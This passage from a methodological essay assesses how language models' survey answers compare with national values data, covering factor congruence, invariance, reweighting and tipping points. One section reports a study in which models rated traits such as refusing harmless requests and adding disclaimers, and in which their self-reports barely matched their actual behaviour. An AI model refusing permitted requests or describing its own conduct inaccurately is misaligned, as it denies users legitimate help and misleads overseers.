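$$\varphi=\frac{\sum_j\lambda_j^{m}\lambda_j^{h}}{\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda_j^{m})^2\,\sum_j(\lambda_j^{h})^2}}$$

with *m* for the model and *h* for humans. It equals 1 when the two sets of loadings are proportional. High values are easy to get when all loadings are positive. Loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 have a congruence of 0.97 with loadings of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, although the order of the items is reversed. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė therefore shuffled the items 500 times to see what chance would produce.

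| Questionnaire | Average congruence | Expected by chance | Models better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | 0.83 | 0.37 | All 30 with a usable solution |
| Work engagement | 0.86 | 0.76 | 27 of 37 |
| Attitudes to change | 0.77 | 0.73 | 16 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | 0.80 | 0.71 | 20 of 37 |

Congruence was highest for work engagement, but that result is much less impressive than the slightly lower congruence for work performance. On attitudes to change, more than half of the models did no better than shuffled items.

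Newer models thus reproduce some human structure, at least when given detailed profiles, but they also exaggerate it. By a common criterion, a third of the pairs of subscales in the human data were too closely related to count as separate traits, compared with two thirds in the models' answers. As with Mistral 7B, the simulated respondents were too consistent. The researchers also tried to check measurement invariance but left it out of their scoring because the factor models did not converge reliably on the shorter subscales. This may be due as much to the small sample, only 100 simulated respondents per model, as to the language models themselves.

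### A questionnaire made for models

Language models may have stable dispositions that differ from those psychologists have found in people. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (June 2026), Contreras tested this idea by writing 300 questions about things models do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests, and having 25 models answer each question 30 times. Each model counted as one respondent.

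Contreras found five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. They appeared in both halves of the data with a congruence of at least 0.957, and Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93 for each. A strict confirmatory model fitted badly enough (CFI = 0.53) to reject the scale by the usual limits. Contreras relies instead on the factors appearing in both halves, which is reasonable with only 25 respondents but leaves the exact structure in doubt.

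Contreras then compared these self-descriptions with behaviour. The models wrote 2,500 replies to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of the replies for the same five traits. The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and people's ratings was 0.09. For guardedness, the trait that people rated most reliably, it was −0.14. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, but self-described verbosity had a correlation of only 0.12 with the number of words the models wrote.

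A model's answers can therefore be consistent but reveal very little about its behavior. This applies to values surveys too, since a model that calls divorce always justifiable may not advise people accordingly. The five factors also don't solve the problem of comparing models with countries. For example, nobody has measured Jordanians' tendency to add disclaimers, which would be an odd trait to measure in people.

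### Testing a single set of answers

Factor analysis depends on variation in the answers, so it cannot be used when a model gives the same answers every time. Researchers can instead check whether a person might plausibly have given those answers, using the means, standard deviations and correlations from the human data to calculate how unusual the combination would be among people.

Suppose that on two ten-point questions people average 5, with a standard deviation of 2.5 and a correlation of 0.7. For standardised answers *z*<sub>1</sub> and *z*<sub>2</sub>, the squared distance from the average person is

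$$D^2=\frac{z_1^2+z_2^2-2\rho z_1z_2}{1-\rho^2}$$

where ρ is the correlation. A model that answers 9 and 8 gets a *D*² of 2.6. If answers are roughly normal, about 28% of people are at least that far from the average. A model that answers 9 and 2 is just as far from the average on each question, but its *D*² is 13, and only about one person in 700 would be that unusual. Treating this model as moderately tolerant because its answers average 5.5 would be a mistake, since hardly anyone with that average answers this way.

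Passing the test shows only that the answers are humanly possible. A model that has memorised typical survey results would pass easily.

### Whether a country has one pattern to match

The checks so far have looked for structure in the model's answers, but a country's answers may lack it too. If half of a country's people answer 1 on abortion and half answer 10, a model that answers 5 or 6 will be close to the country's average but far from the view of anyone who lives there.

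One way to check is *cultural consensus theory*, which the anthropologists Kimball Romney and Susan Weller developed with the psychologist William Batchelder in the 1980s. Researchers normally use factor analysis to find items that go together, but here they use it to find people who answer alike. If everyone draws on one shared set of answers and some know it better than others, the agreement between two people should equal the product of how well each knows it. A single factor should then account for most of the agreement. A common rule of thumb is that the first eigenvalue of the table of agreement between people, which measures how much the first factor explains, should be at least three times the second.

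Suppose a country's sample has 100 people in two camps of 50. If answers correlate at 0.5 within a camp and at 0.2 between camps, the first two eigenvalues are 35.5 and 15.5. Their ratio is only 2.3, so the country does not have one consensus, and a researcher should compare the model with each camp separately. If answers also correlated at 0.5 between camps, the second eigenvalue would be 0.5 and there would be one clear pattern.

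Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied the theory to World Values Survey data from 10 countries in 12 domains. They found that models often misrepresent how opinion is structured within a country. Some models produced no coherent consensus and others produced far more agreement than exists among people, and a single agreement score would not reveal either fault.

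The theory fits shared knowledge better than it fits values. Its inventors had in mind questions such as which illnesses are contagious, where some people can know the answers better than others. Disagreeing with the majority about abortion does not mean that someone is badly informed about their own culture. For values, the check is therefore best used to find out whether there is one camp or several, without treating the majority's answers as correct.

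### When only single questions are left

If a model's answers don't have the same structure as people's answers, the model's average score does not measure its position on a construct such as tolerance. We therefore can't say how tolerant the model is, or whether it is closer to Swedish or Jordanian levels of tolerance. Perfectly comparable human data would not change this, because measurement invariance between Sweden and Jordan only shows that the survey measures the same thing among people in those two countries.

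We can still compare answers question by question. For example, we can say that a model calls divorce justifiable 8 times out of 10, and that this matches what people say in one country more than in another. This describes only the model's answers, but that is enough for many purposes. If people ask a chatbot whether divorce is wrong, its answer can influence them whether or not there is an attitude behind it. Researchers should report the results for each question separately, with its exact wording and format, because averaging across questions would again assume that they measure the same construct.

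A model can still be scored on a formative index such as Welzel's, but the score means little unless it predicts how the model behaves. Contreras's results on this point are not encouraging.

### Predicting answers without a shared construct

A study that only aims to reproduce survey answers does not need questions that measure the same construct in models and people, or scales that are comparable across countries. A model that can predict what share of Jordanians will call divorce justifiable is useful even if it arrives at its answers differently from people. Sühr and colleagues discuss a related defence of benchmarks by Moritz Hardt, who argues that benchmarks have driven progress by ranking models reliably, whatever the scores measure. They accept the point about rankings but doubt that a comparison between people and models on one task will hold on another.

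However, the case for prediction applies to fewer uses than it seems to, because many users want to know how answers relate to each other or to people's circumstances. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that the models reproduced one such relationship well. When the researchers changed a profile from employee to manager, the models' answers nearly always moved in the same direction as the real difference between the two groups, and by about the same amount (0.49 standard deviations, against 0.46 in people).

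The simulated answers did not reproduce other relationships. A statistical model trained on them predicted real people's outcomes worse than guessing the average would have, with an R² of −0.14, compared with 0.28 when it was trained on real answers. Simulated respondents might be enough for finding out whether managers are more engaged, but they would not be enough for building a predictive model.

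A claim that a model predicts people's answers also needs a baseline. In the Lithuanian audit, the best language model scored 0.81 on an overall measure of similarity to the human data. A simple statistical generator that used no language model scored 0.82, though it had the advantage of being fitted to the other 163 employees' real answers to the same questions. The real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.89.

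The obvious baseline for how far a model's answers are from a country's real ones is how far countries are from each other. Khan and colleagues asked models to answer as people from 15 countries and compared the results with real survey answers. With a standard prompt, the distance between models and people was on average 6.1 times the distance between people in different countries. With a prompt optimised using real survey answers, it was still 1.9 times as large. Part of this may come from comparing a model's single answers with national averages, which are rarely extreme. Even so, another surveyed country's answers would have been a better guide to what Jordanians think than the answers from one of these models.

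## Carrying out the whole separation on one data set

Each of these checks deals with one possible cause of a regional gap. To find out how much of a gap comes from the model, researchers have to run all of them on the same data. The order matters because several checks remove questions, leaving fewer for the later ones.

### An example with six questions

Suppose researchers want to test whether a language model's views on private life are closer to those of people in country A than in country B. They write this claim down before looking at any answers. The claim is about values, so they need scales that are comparable across the two countries.

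The invented survey asks how justifiable six things are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The researchers asked the model the official questions 30 times, wording the instruction differently each time. The gap on a question is how much further the model's average answer is from B's mean than from A's.

| Question | Model's average | Model's standard deviation | Mean in A | Mean in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
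| Divorce | 9.0 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Abortion | 6.0 | 2.0 | 6.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Homosexuality | 10.0 | 0 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Sex before marriage | 9.0 | 0.8 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Living together unmarried | 9.0 | 0.6 | 8.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Contraception | 9.5 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 6.0 | 1.5 |

The average gap is 3.0 points, so the model looks much closer to A.

The researchers then remove questions on which the model's answer varies too much across wordings to show which country it is closer to. On abortion, the midpoint between the two countries is 5.25. The model's answers average 6 with a standard deviation of 2, so about 35% of wordings would put it closer to B. On the other five questions, almost no wording would. Without the abortion question, the average gap rises to 3.3.

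Nguyen and Ahmad instead recommend excluding any question with a noise-to-signal ratio above 1. In their data, this rule removes a median of four of the ten questions per model, and more than half of the questions for three of the twelve models. Different models lose different questions, which makes the models hard to compare, so the midpoint rule is better for comparing countries.

The next step is to check comparability. Two people who compared B's questionnaire with the English version noticed that its phrase for living together suggests an illicit affair. This is consistent with a factor model of the human answers, in which the intercept for this question is 2 points too low in B. Dropping the question brings the average gap back to 3.0, while keeping it and adding 2 points to B's mean gives 2.9. The two results are close, but both assume that the other questions are comparable.

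In real data, dropping questions can change the results more than adjusting the scores. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* reanalysed 12 questions on whether scientists are trustworthy and found equal loadings but unequal intercepts across 68 countries and regions. Alignment worked for only two of the scale's four parts, so the adjusted scores use six of the 12 questions. The new ranking correlated with the original at 0.971, but 62 of the 68 places changed position, by a median of three ranks and at most 15.

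Most of that movement did not come from alignment. Dropping the same six questions without adjusting anything also changed the ranks of 62 places and gave the same correlation. Aligning the remaining six then changed the ranks of 36 places, by a median of one rank. Researchers should therefore report a model's regional gap on the full scale, on the reduced scale, and on the reduced scale after adjustment. Otherwise readers may attribute to the adjustment a change that came from dropping questions.

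### The midpoint baseline and the make-up of the samples

On the four questions that remain in the example, a respondent who always answered 5.5, the middle of the scale, would be on average 2.25 points from A's means and 1.0 from B's. Middling answers would therefore make a model look closer to B, so they cannot explain a gap in favour of A. It is better to report this baseline next to the model's gap than to subtract it, because subtracting it would raise the gap to 4.25 points even though the model is no closer to A.

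The samples may also contain different kinds of people. To correct for this, researchers can give each respondent the weight

$$w_p=\frac{s_p}{P(c\mid X_p)}$$

where *s* is the respondent's ordinary survey weight and *P*(*c* | *X*) is the probability that someone with the respondent's characteristics *X* lives in their country *c*. People who are unusual for their country count for more, and people who are typical of it count for less.

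Suppose the two samples are equally large, and 50% of respondents in A and 20% in B are graduates. In the combined sample, a graduate has a 29% chance of being from B, and a non-graduate has a 62% chance. Graduates in B get a weight of 3.5 and non-graduates get 1.6, which raises the graduates' share in B to 35%. The same calculation lowers their share in A to 35%. If graduates in both countries answer a point higher than non-graduates, A's means fall by 0.15, B's rise by 0.15, and the gap shrinks from 3.0 to 2.7.

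The method fails when some kinds of people are nearly absent from a country. A respondent with a probability of 0.005 would count 200 times, so researchers usually cap the weights or leave such people out. They also have to decide which characteristics to equalise. Few people would object to equalising age, but giving every country the same mix of religions removes part of what many people mean by culture, so a gap that shrinks as a result was not necessarily spurious.

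| Stage | Questions | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 6 | 3.0 |
| Without the unstable answer | 5 | 3.3 |
| Without the mistranslated question | 4 | 3.0 |
| With the same share of graduates | 4 | 2.7 |

### How large a fault would close the gap

None of these steps can detect a fault that lowers B's answers to all four remaining questions by the same amount. Researchers can still work out how large such a fault would have to be. Sokolov writes the answer of person *i* in country *g* to question *j* as

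$$y_{ijg}=\eta_{ijg}+u_{jg}+\varepsilon_{ijg}$$

where η is the person's real view, ε is random error, and *u* is an error that affects everyone in the country alike. The *tipping point* is the size of *u* that would reduce the gap to zero.

In the example, the model's answers are above the means of both countries. Raising B's means by a point therefore brings B a point closer to the model, and the tipping point is 2.7 points on each of the four questions. If the fault affected only three questions, it would have to be at least 3.6 points on each. A fault in only two of B's questions could not fully close the gap. Even if B's true means on divorce and homosexuality equalled the model's answers, a gap of 0.03 would remain. The fault could also be split between the countries, with B's answers 1.35 points too low and A's 1.35 points too high.

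Whether a fault of 2.7 points is believable depends on how large such faults are in practice. If answers have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, 2.7 points is about 1.1 standard deviations, slightly more than the largest difference between two survey programmes in *What Societies Are Polarized About*.

Sokolov gives an extreme example of how answering habits can create a false difference between countries. Two countries are equally favourable towards something, but on a four-point scale everyone in one chooses 4 and everyone in the other chooses 3. This false difference is a third of the scale's range, slightly more than a 2.7-point difference on a ten-point scale, which is 30%. Sokolov also notes that actual differences in response style between countries are often small.

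So a fault of 2.7 points is unlikely but possible, particularly because all four questions use the word "justifiable". An experiment with a few hundred bilingual people would easily detect a fault of that size if the wording caused it.

The tipping point is much lower if the claim is about tolerance in general rather than these four questions alone. After reweighting, the gaps on the four questions are 2.2, 4.7, 2.7 and 1.2 points, with a mean of 2.7. Treating them as a sample of questions the survey might have asked gives a 95% confidence interval for the mean gap of 0.4 to 5.0 points. At the lower end, a fault of 0.4 points would close the gap, and one slightly harsh word could cause a fault that large. The researchers should report both 2.7 for the questions they asked and 0.4 as the cautious figure for tolerance as a whole.

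When the model's answer is between the two countries' means, or when the correction would push B's mean past the model's answer, researchers have to move B's means in small steps and recompute the gap each time. They have to do the same for a score that measures the distance to each respondent, because moving every answer in B brings some respondents closer to the model and others further away.

### The European study by Wightman and colleagues

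The most complete attempt is Wightman and colleagues' August 2026 study. It compares ten models with 50,116 respondents in 30 countries from the eleventh round of the European Social Survey. The models are two versions of GPT, three of Claude, two of DeepSeek and three of Mistral. Mistral Medium 3.5 counts twice because the researchers ran it at two levels of reasoning effort. All ten are older than the leading models of December 2026.

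The researchers dropped eight question wordings that at least one model never answered. Most were about controversial topics or particular institutions, so dropping them could have hidden part of a gap. Average agreement ranged from 0.58 for GPT-5.5 to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.7. To compare countries, the researchers subtracted each model's overall average from its agreement with each country, then averaged the results across models. Sweden and Bulgaria differed most, by 0.0896.

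This spread is unlikely to be due to sampling chance. The researchers drew 5,000 new samples from the respondents and from the models' repeated answers. DeepSeek-V4 was the least steady model; its most frequent answer changed at least once on 23 of 45 questions. The models' overall scores moved noticeably, but the differences between countries stayed much the same.

Reweighting made little difference either. Wightman and colleagues reweighted on 15 characteristics, including education, income, occupation, religion and time spent online. A statistical model correctly predicted a respondent's country from these characteristics 35% of the time, far better than chance with 30 countries, so the samples clearly differed in make-up. But giving every country roughly the same make-up reduced the standard deviation of the country averages by only 1% for DeepSeek-V4 and 15% for Mistral Large, with the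 other language models in between. For six of the ten language models, the reduction was not statistically significant.

After reweighting, the countries still differed most in religious denomination, which is also the characteristic with the widest spread in agreement. Muslim and Eastern Orthodox respondents differed from Protestants by 0.051. Better balance on religion might therefore have reduced the gap between countries somewhat more. Results for single countries could also depend on how the researchers handled people with unusual profiles. Israel was about 0.02 below average before reweighting. It was close to average when the researchers capped the weights, but stayed below average when they left those people out.

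The evidence on extreme answers is less complete. Wightman and colleagues calculated the midpoint baseline for social groups but not for countries, so we cannot tell how much closer a respondent who always chose the middle would be to Swedes than to Bulgarians. They did plot agreement against how extreme people's answers were, with an average for each country. For Mistral Large and one Claude model (Opus 4.7 in the main text but Opus 4.6 in the appendix), agreement clearly fell as answers became more extreme. The other eight models showed no clear pattern of this kind, so extreme answering is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap.

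| Possible cause | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in the survey samples | Drew new samples of respondents | Country differences remained |
| Variation in repeated model answers | Drew new samples of model answers | Country differences remained |
| Different make-up of the samples | Reweighted on 15 characteristics | Spread fell by 1% to 15% |
| Extreme answering | Compared it with agreement | Clear link for two models |
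| Unequal intercepts | Cited earlier research | No test |
| Translation of the questionnaire | Nothing | No test |
| Wording of the prompt | Nothing | No test |
| Language of the prompt | Used English only | No test |

Wightman and colleagues cite earlier work as suggesting that the concepts are "sufficiently stable across the countries considered". Those sources do not support this for agreement scores. Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz found unequal intercepts for Schwartz's 21 value portraits, and Alemán and Woods studied a different survey, the World Values Survey. Neither source tested the other questions, which make up more than half of the total and cover topics such as climate change, gender equality and gay rights.

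Across all the questions, a respondent's country alone explained 7.3% of the variation in agreement for Mistral Large, 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, and 15% to 22% for the other models. This was at least as much as the 15 social characteristics explained together. On the 21 portraits alone, country explained much less for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models, and also less relative to the social characteristics. For Claude Opus 4.6, country still explained far more than the characteristics did.

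A shorter questionnaire gives noisier scores, but noise would weaken the effects of country and social characteristics about equally, so it does not explain why the country effect weakened more. Wightman and colleagues suggest that the broader questions capture a country's political climate and media. That is plausible, since opinions on adoption by same-sex couples follow national debates more closely than general feelings about adventure or tradition do. But a measurement problem could also explain the result, because the country effect is larger on the questions with less evidence of comparability across countries. The study's results are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

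We can use the published figures to estimate roughly how far measurement faults would have to move people's answers to create a gap of 0.0896. If a person's answer moves by one step, agreement on that question changes by at most 1 divided by the number of options. The faults would therefore have to move answers by at least 0.54 steps on six-option questions, 0.45 steps on five-option questions and almost a full point on questions from 0 to 10. They would also have to do this on nearly every question, and always in the direction that makes Bulgarians look further from the models or Swedes look closer.

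Translation errors alone are unlikely to be that consistent over so many topics. A habit of agreeing would partly cancel out on the questions about gay men and lesbians, which include statements in both directions, but not on the portraits, which all use the same format. The contrast between Sweden and Bulgaria is therefore probably too large for the questionnaire to explain entirely. The order of countries in the middle of the ranking is far less certain. For most models, the country averages have a standard deviation of about 0.025, equivalent to 0.15 steps on a six-option question, and a small change in wording could shift answers by that much.

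### Sorting the measures of the cultural map

Most studies of models use the cultural map or other World Values Survey questions, for which the evidence on comparability is weaker. For the map's ten measures, we can combine that evidence with the noise ratios that Nguyen and Ahmad calculated for twelve models.

| Measure | Comparable across countries? | Median noise ratio | Models above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
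| Homosexuality | Approximately, as one of the choice items; weakest in several Muslim-majority countries | 0.57 | 27% |
| Abortion | Approximately, as one of the choice items | 1.38 | 55% |
| Autonomy index | No, judging by similar items | 0.00 | 25% |
| Postmaterialism index | No | 1.18 | 50% |
| Trust in people | Doubtful; "most people" means different things | 0.96 | 42% |
| Importance of God | Doubtful; scales of religiosity work only within groups of countries | 0.95 | 42% |
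| National pride | Doubtful; people have different things in mind | 1.05 | 64% |
| Respect for authority | Doubtful; its map axis is mostly not comparable | 0.42 | 33% |
| Signing petitions | Doubtful; its map axis is mostly not comparable | 0.81 | 50% |
| Happiness | Doubtful; its map axis is mostly not comparable | 0.87 | 33% |

Homosexuality is the only measure with some evidence of comparability and a median noise ratio below 1. Six of the ten measures are single questions. Alemán and Woods tested the map's two axes and found them mostly not comparable outside a few Western post-industrial societies, but a result for a whole axis does not show which of its questions are at fault. Sokolov quotes another methodologist as saying that the equivalence of a single question "cannot be tested but must be assumed". Other evidence can still raise doubts about a question. For example, people in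 Germany, Britain, Mexico, Spain and the United States associate different things with the question about national pride.

Four of the single questions have a further problem. They ask how happy respondents are, whether they have signed a petition, how important God is in their life and how proud they are of their nationality. A language model has no nationality and has signed no petitions, so it can only invent a respondent or describe a typical one.

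On the homosexuality question, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B chose 10, the most permissive option, every time they answered. Nguyen and Ahmad name Phi3-Mini as a fourth such model, but their table shows a standard deviation of about 1.5 for its answers. Answers at the end of the scale can look steadier than they are, because a prompt that would make the model more permissive can't raise the score. A model that always answers 10 is also closest to the country with the highest mean, so ranking countries by their closeness to the model just ranks them by their tolerance in the survey.

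Still, the scale is unlikely to explain a large gap on this question. If people in one country average 8 and those in another average 2, a model that answers 10 is 6 points further from the second country than from the first. No plausible translation of "justifiable" would produce a difference that large. The evidence is weaker for countries such as Jordan and Morocco, where answers about homosexuality were only loosely related to those about divorce and abortion. The gap there probably reflects a real difference in what people say about homosexuality, but it is a poor guide to their tolerance in other private matters.

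The low median ratio also hides differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer about homosexuality under 25 of 29 alternative instructions than under the reference one, and its answers had a standard deviation of 1.23 points. Its ratio was still only 0.57, because the models differ more from each other on this question than on any other. This instability matters more when the countries being compared have similar means. A model whose answers vary by about a point is clearly closer to a mean of 8 than to a mean of 2, but it could be closer to either when the means are 6 and 8.

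Abortion belongs to the same approximately comparable set, but most models answer it less steadily. The ratio again varied widely around the median. It was 0.00 for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, 1.38 for GPT-4o and 5.56 for AceGPT-7B. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 0.34, which may be too low because Anthropic's interface did not let the researchers vary the random seed. It therefore makes sense to judge stability separately for each model rather than discard the question for all of them.

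Autonomy has the opposite problem, because half or more of the models gave the same answer under every instruction and seed, but the human survey measure is doubtful. The items that failed in Sokolov's test are similar but not identical to those in the map's index. If independence and obedience do not form one scale in the same way everywhere, we cannot tell whose idea of autonomy a model's answer matches, even when that answer is very steady. Postmaterialism has both problems, since the index is not comparable even within Western Europe and half of the models answer it too unsteadily.

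Four measures (trust, God, homosexuality and autonomy) have a ratio below 1 for GPT-4o, which Tao and colleagues placed next to Finland. Of these, only homosexuality also has evidence of comparability among people, and GPT-4o always gives that question the highest possible answer. GPT-4o's map position is still a valid summary of ten answers, but only that one question provides both kinds of support for treating the position as evidence about shared values.

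### The study that nobody has published

No study appears to have recomputed the gaps between models and countries on a scale first tested for invariance. The closest attempts each lack a necessary part.

*GYROval*, from September 2026, discusses invariance and also tests how stable models' answers are. It gives 20 models 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible courses of action, and scores how often a model chooses the more secular or emancipative one. The models' ranking was broadly stable across topics, roles, languages and temperatures, although their scores could shift by more than 20% of the scale.

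But no people have answered the scenarios, so the benchmark has no regional gap to separate. One of its eight facets is named after the choice items, but a model's answers to new scenarios do not place it on the scale of the original questions. The order of the options was also fixed, and the option that counts towards the score came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios that the researchers could classify automatically. A model that tends to pick the second option would therefore look more secular and emancipative than it is.

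Libovický used actual World Values Survey questions but compared correlations. Correlations do not depend on intercepts, so they cannot show whether a mean of 7 reflects the same attitude in two countries.

Others have tried to include language models in the invariance test itself. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) considered a joint test of language models and people but could not run it, because no language model's answers fitted any of the human personality models. The language models in that study are old, but the more recent audits of models' answers had similar problems.

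The missing study could still begin with the three choice items, without treating the model as a group of respondents. Researchers would have to repeat Sokolov's test on the seventh wave, because most studies of models use that wave. They would then ask several current models the official questions on divorce, abortion and homosexuality under many instructions. Finally, they would compare the gaps from raw and adjusted country means and report the tipping point for each pair of regions. With only three questions, they could say little about tolerance in general. In the example, dropping contraception from the four questions would widen the 95% confidence interval to between −0.1 and 6.5 points, even though the average gap would rise to 3.2.
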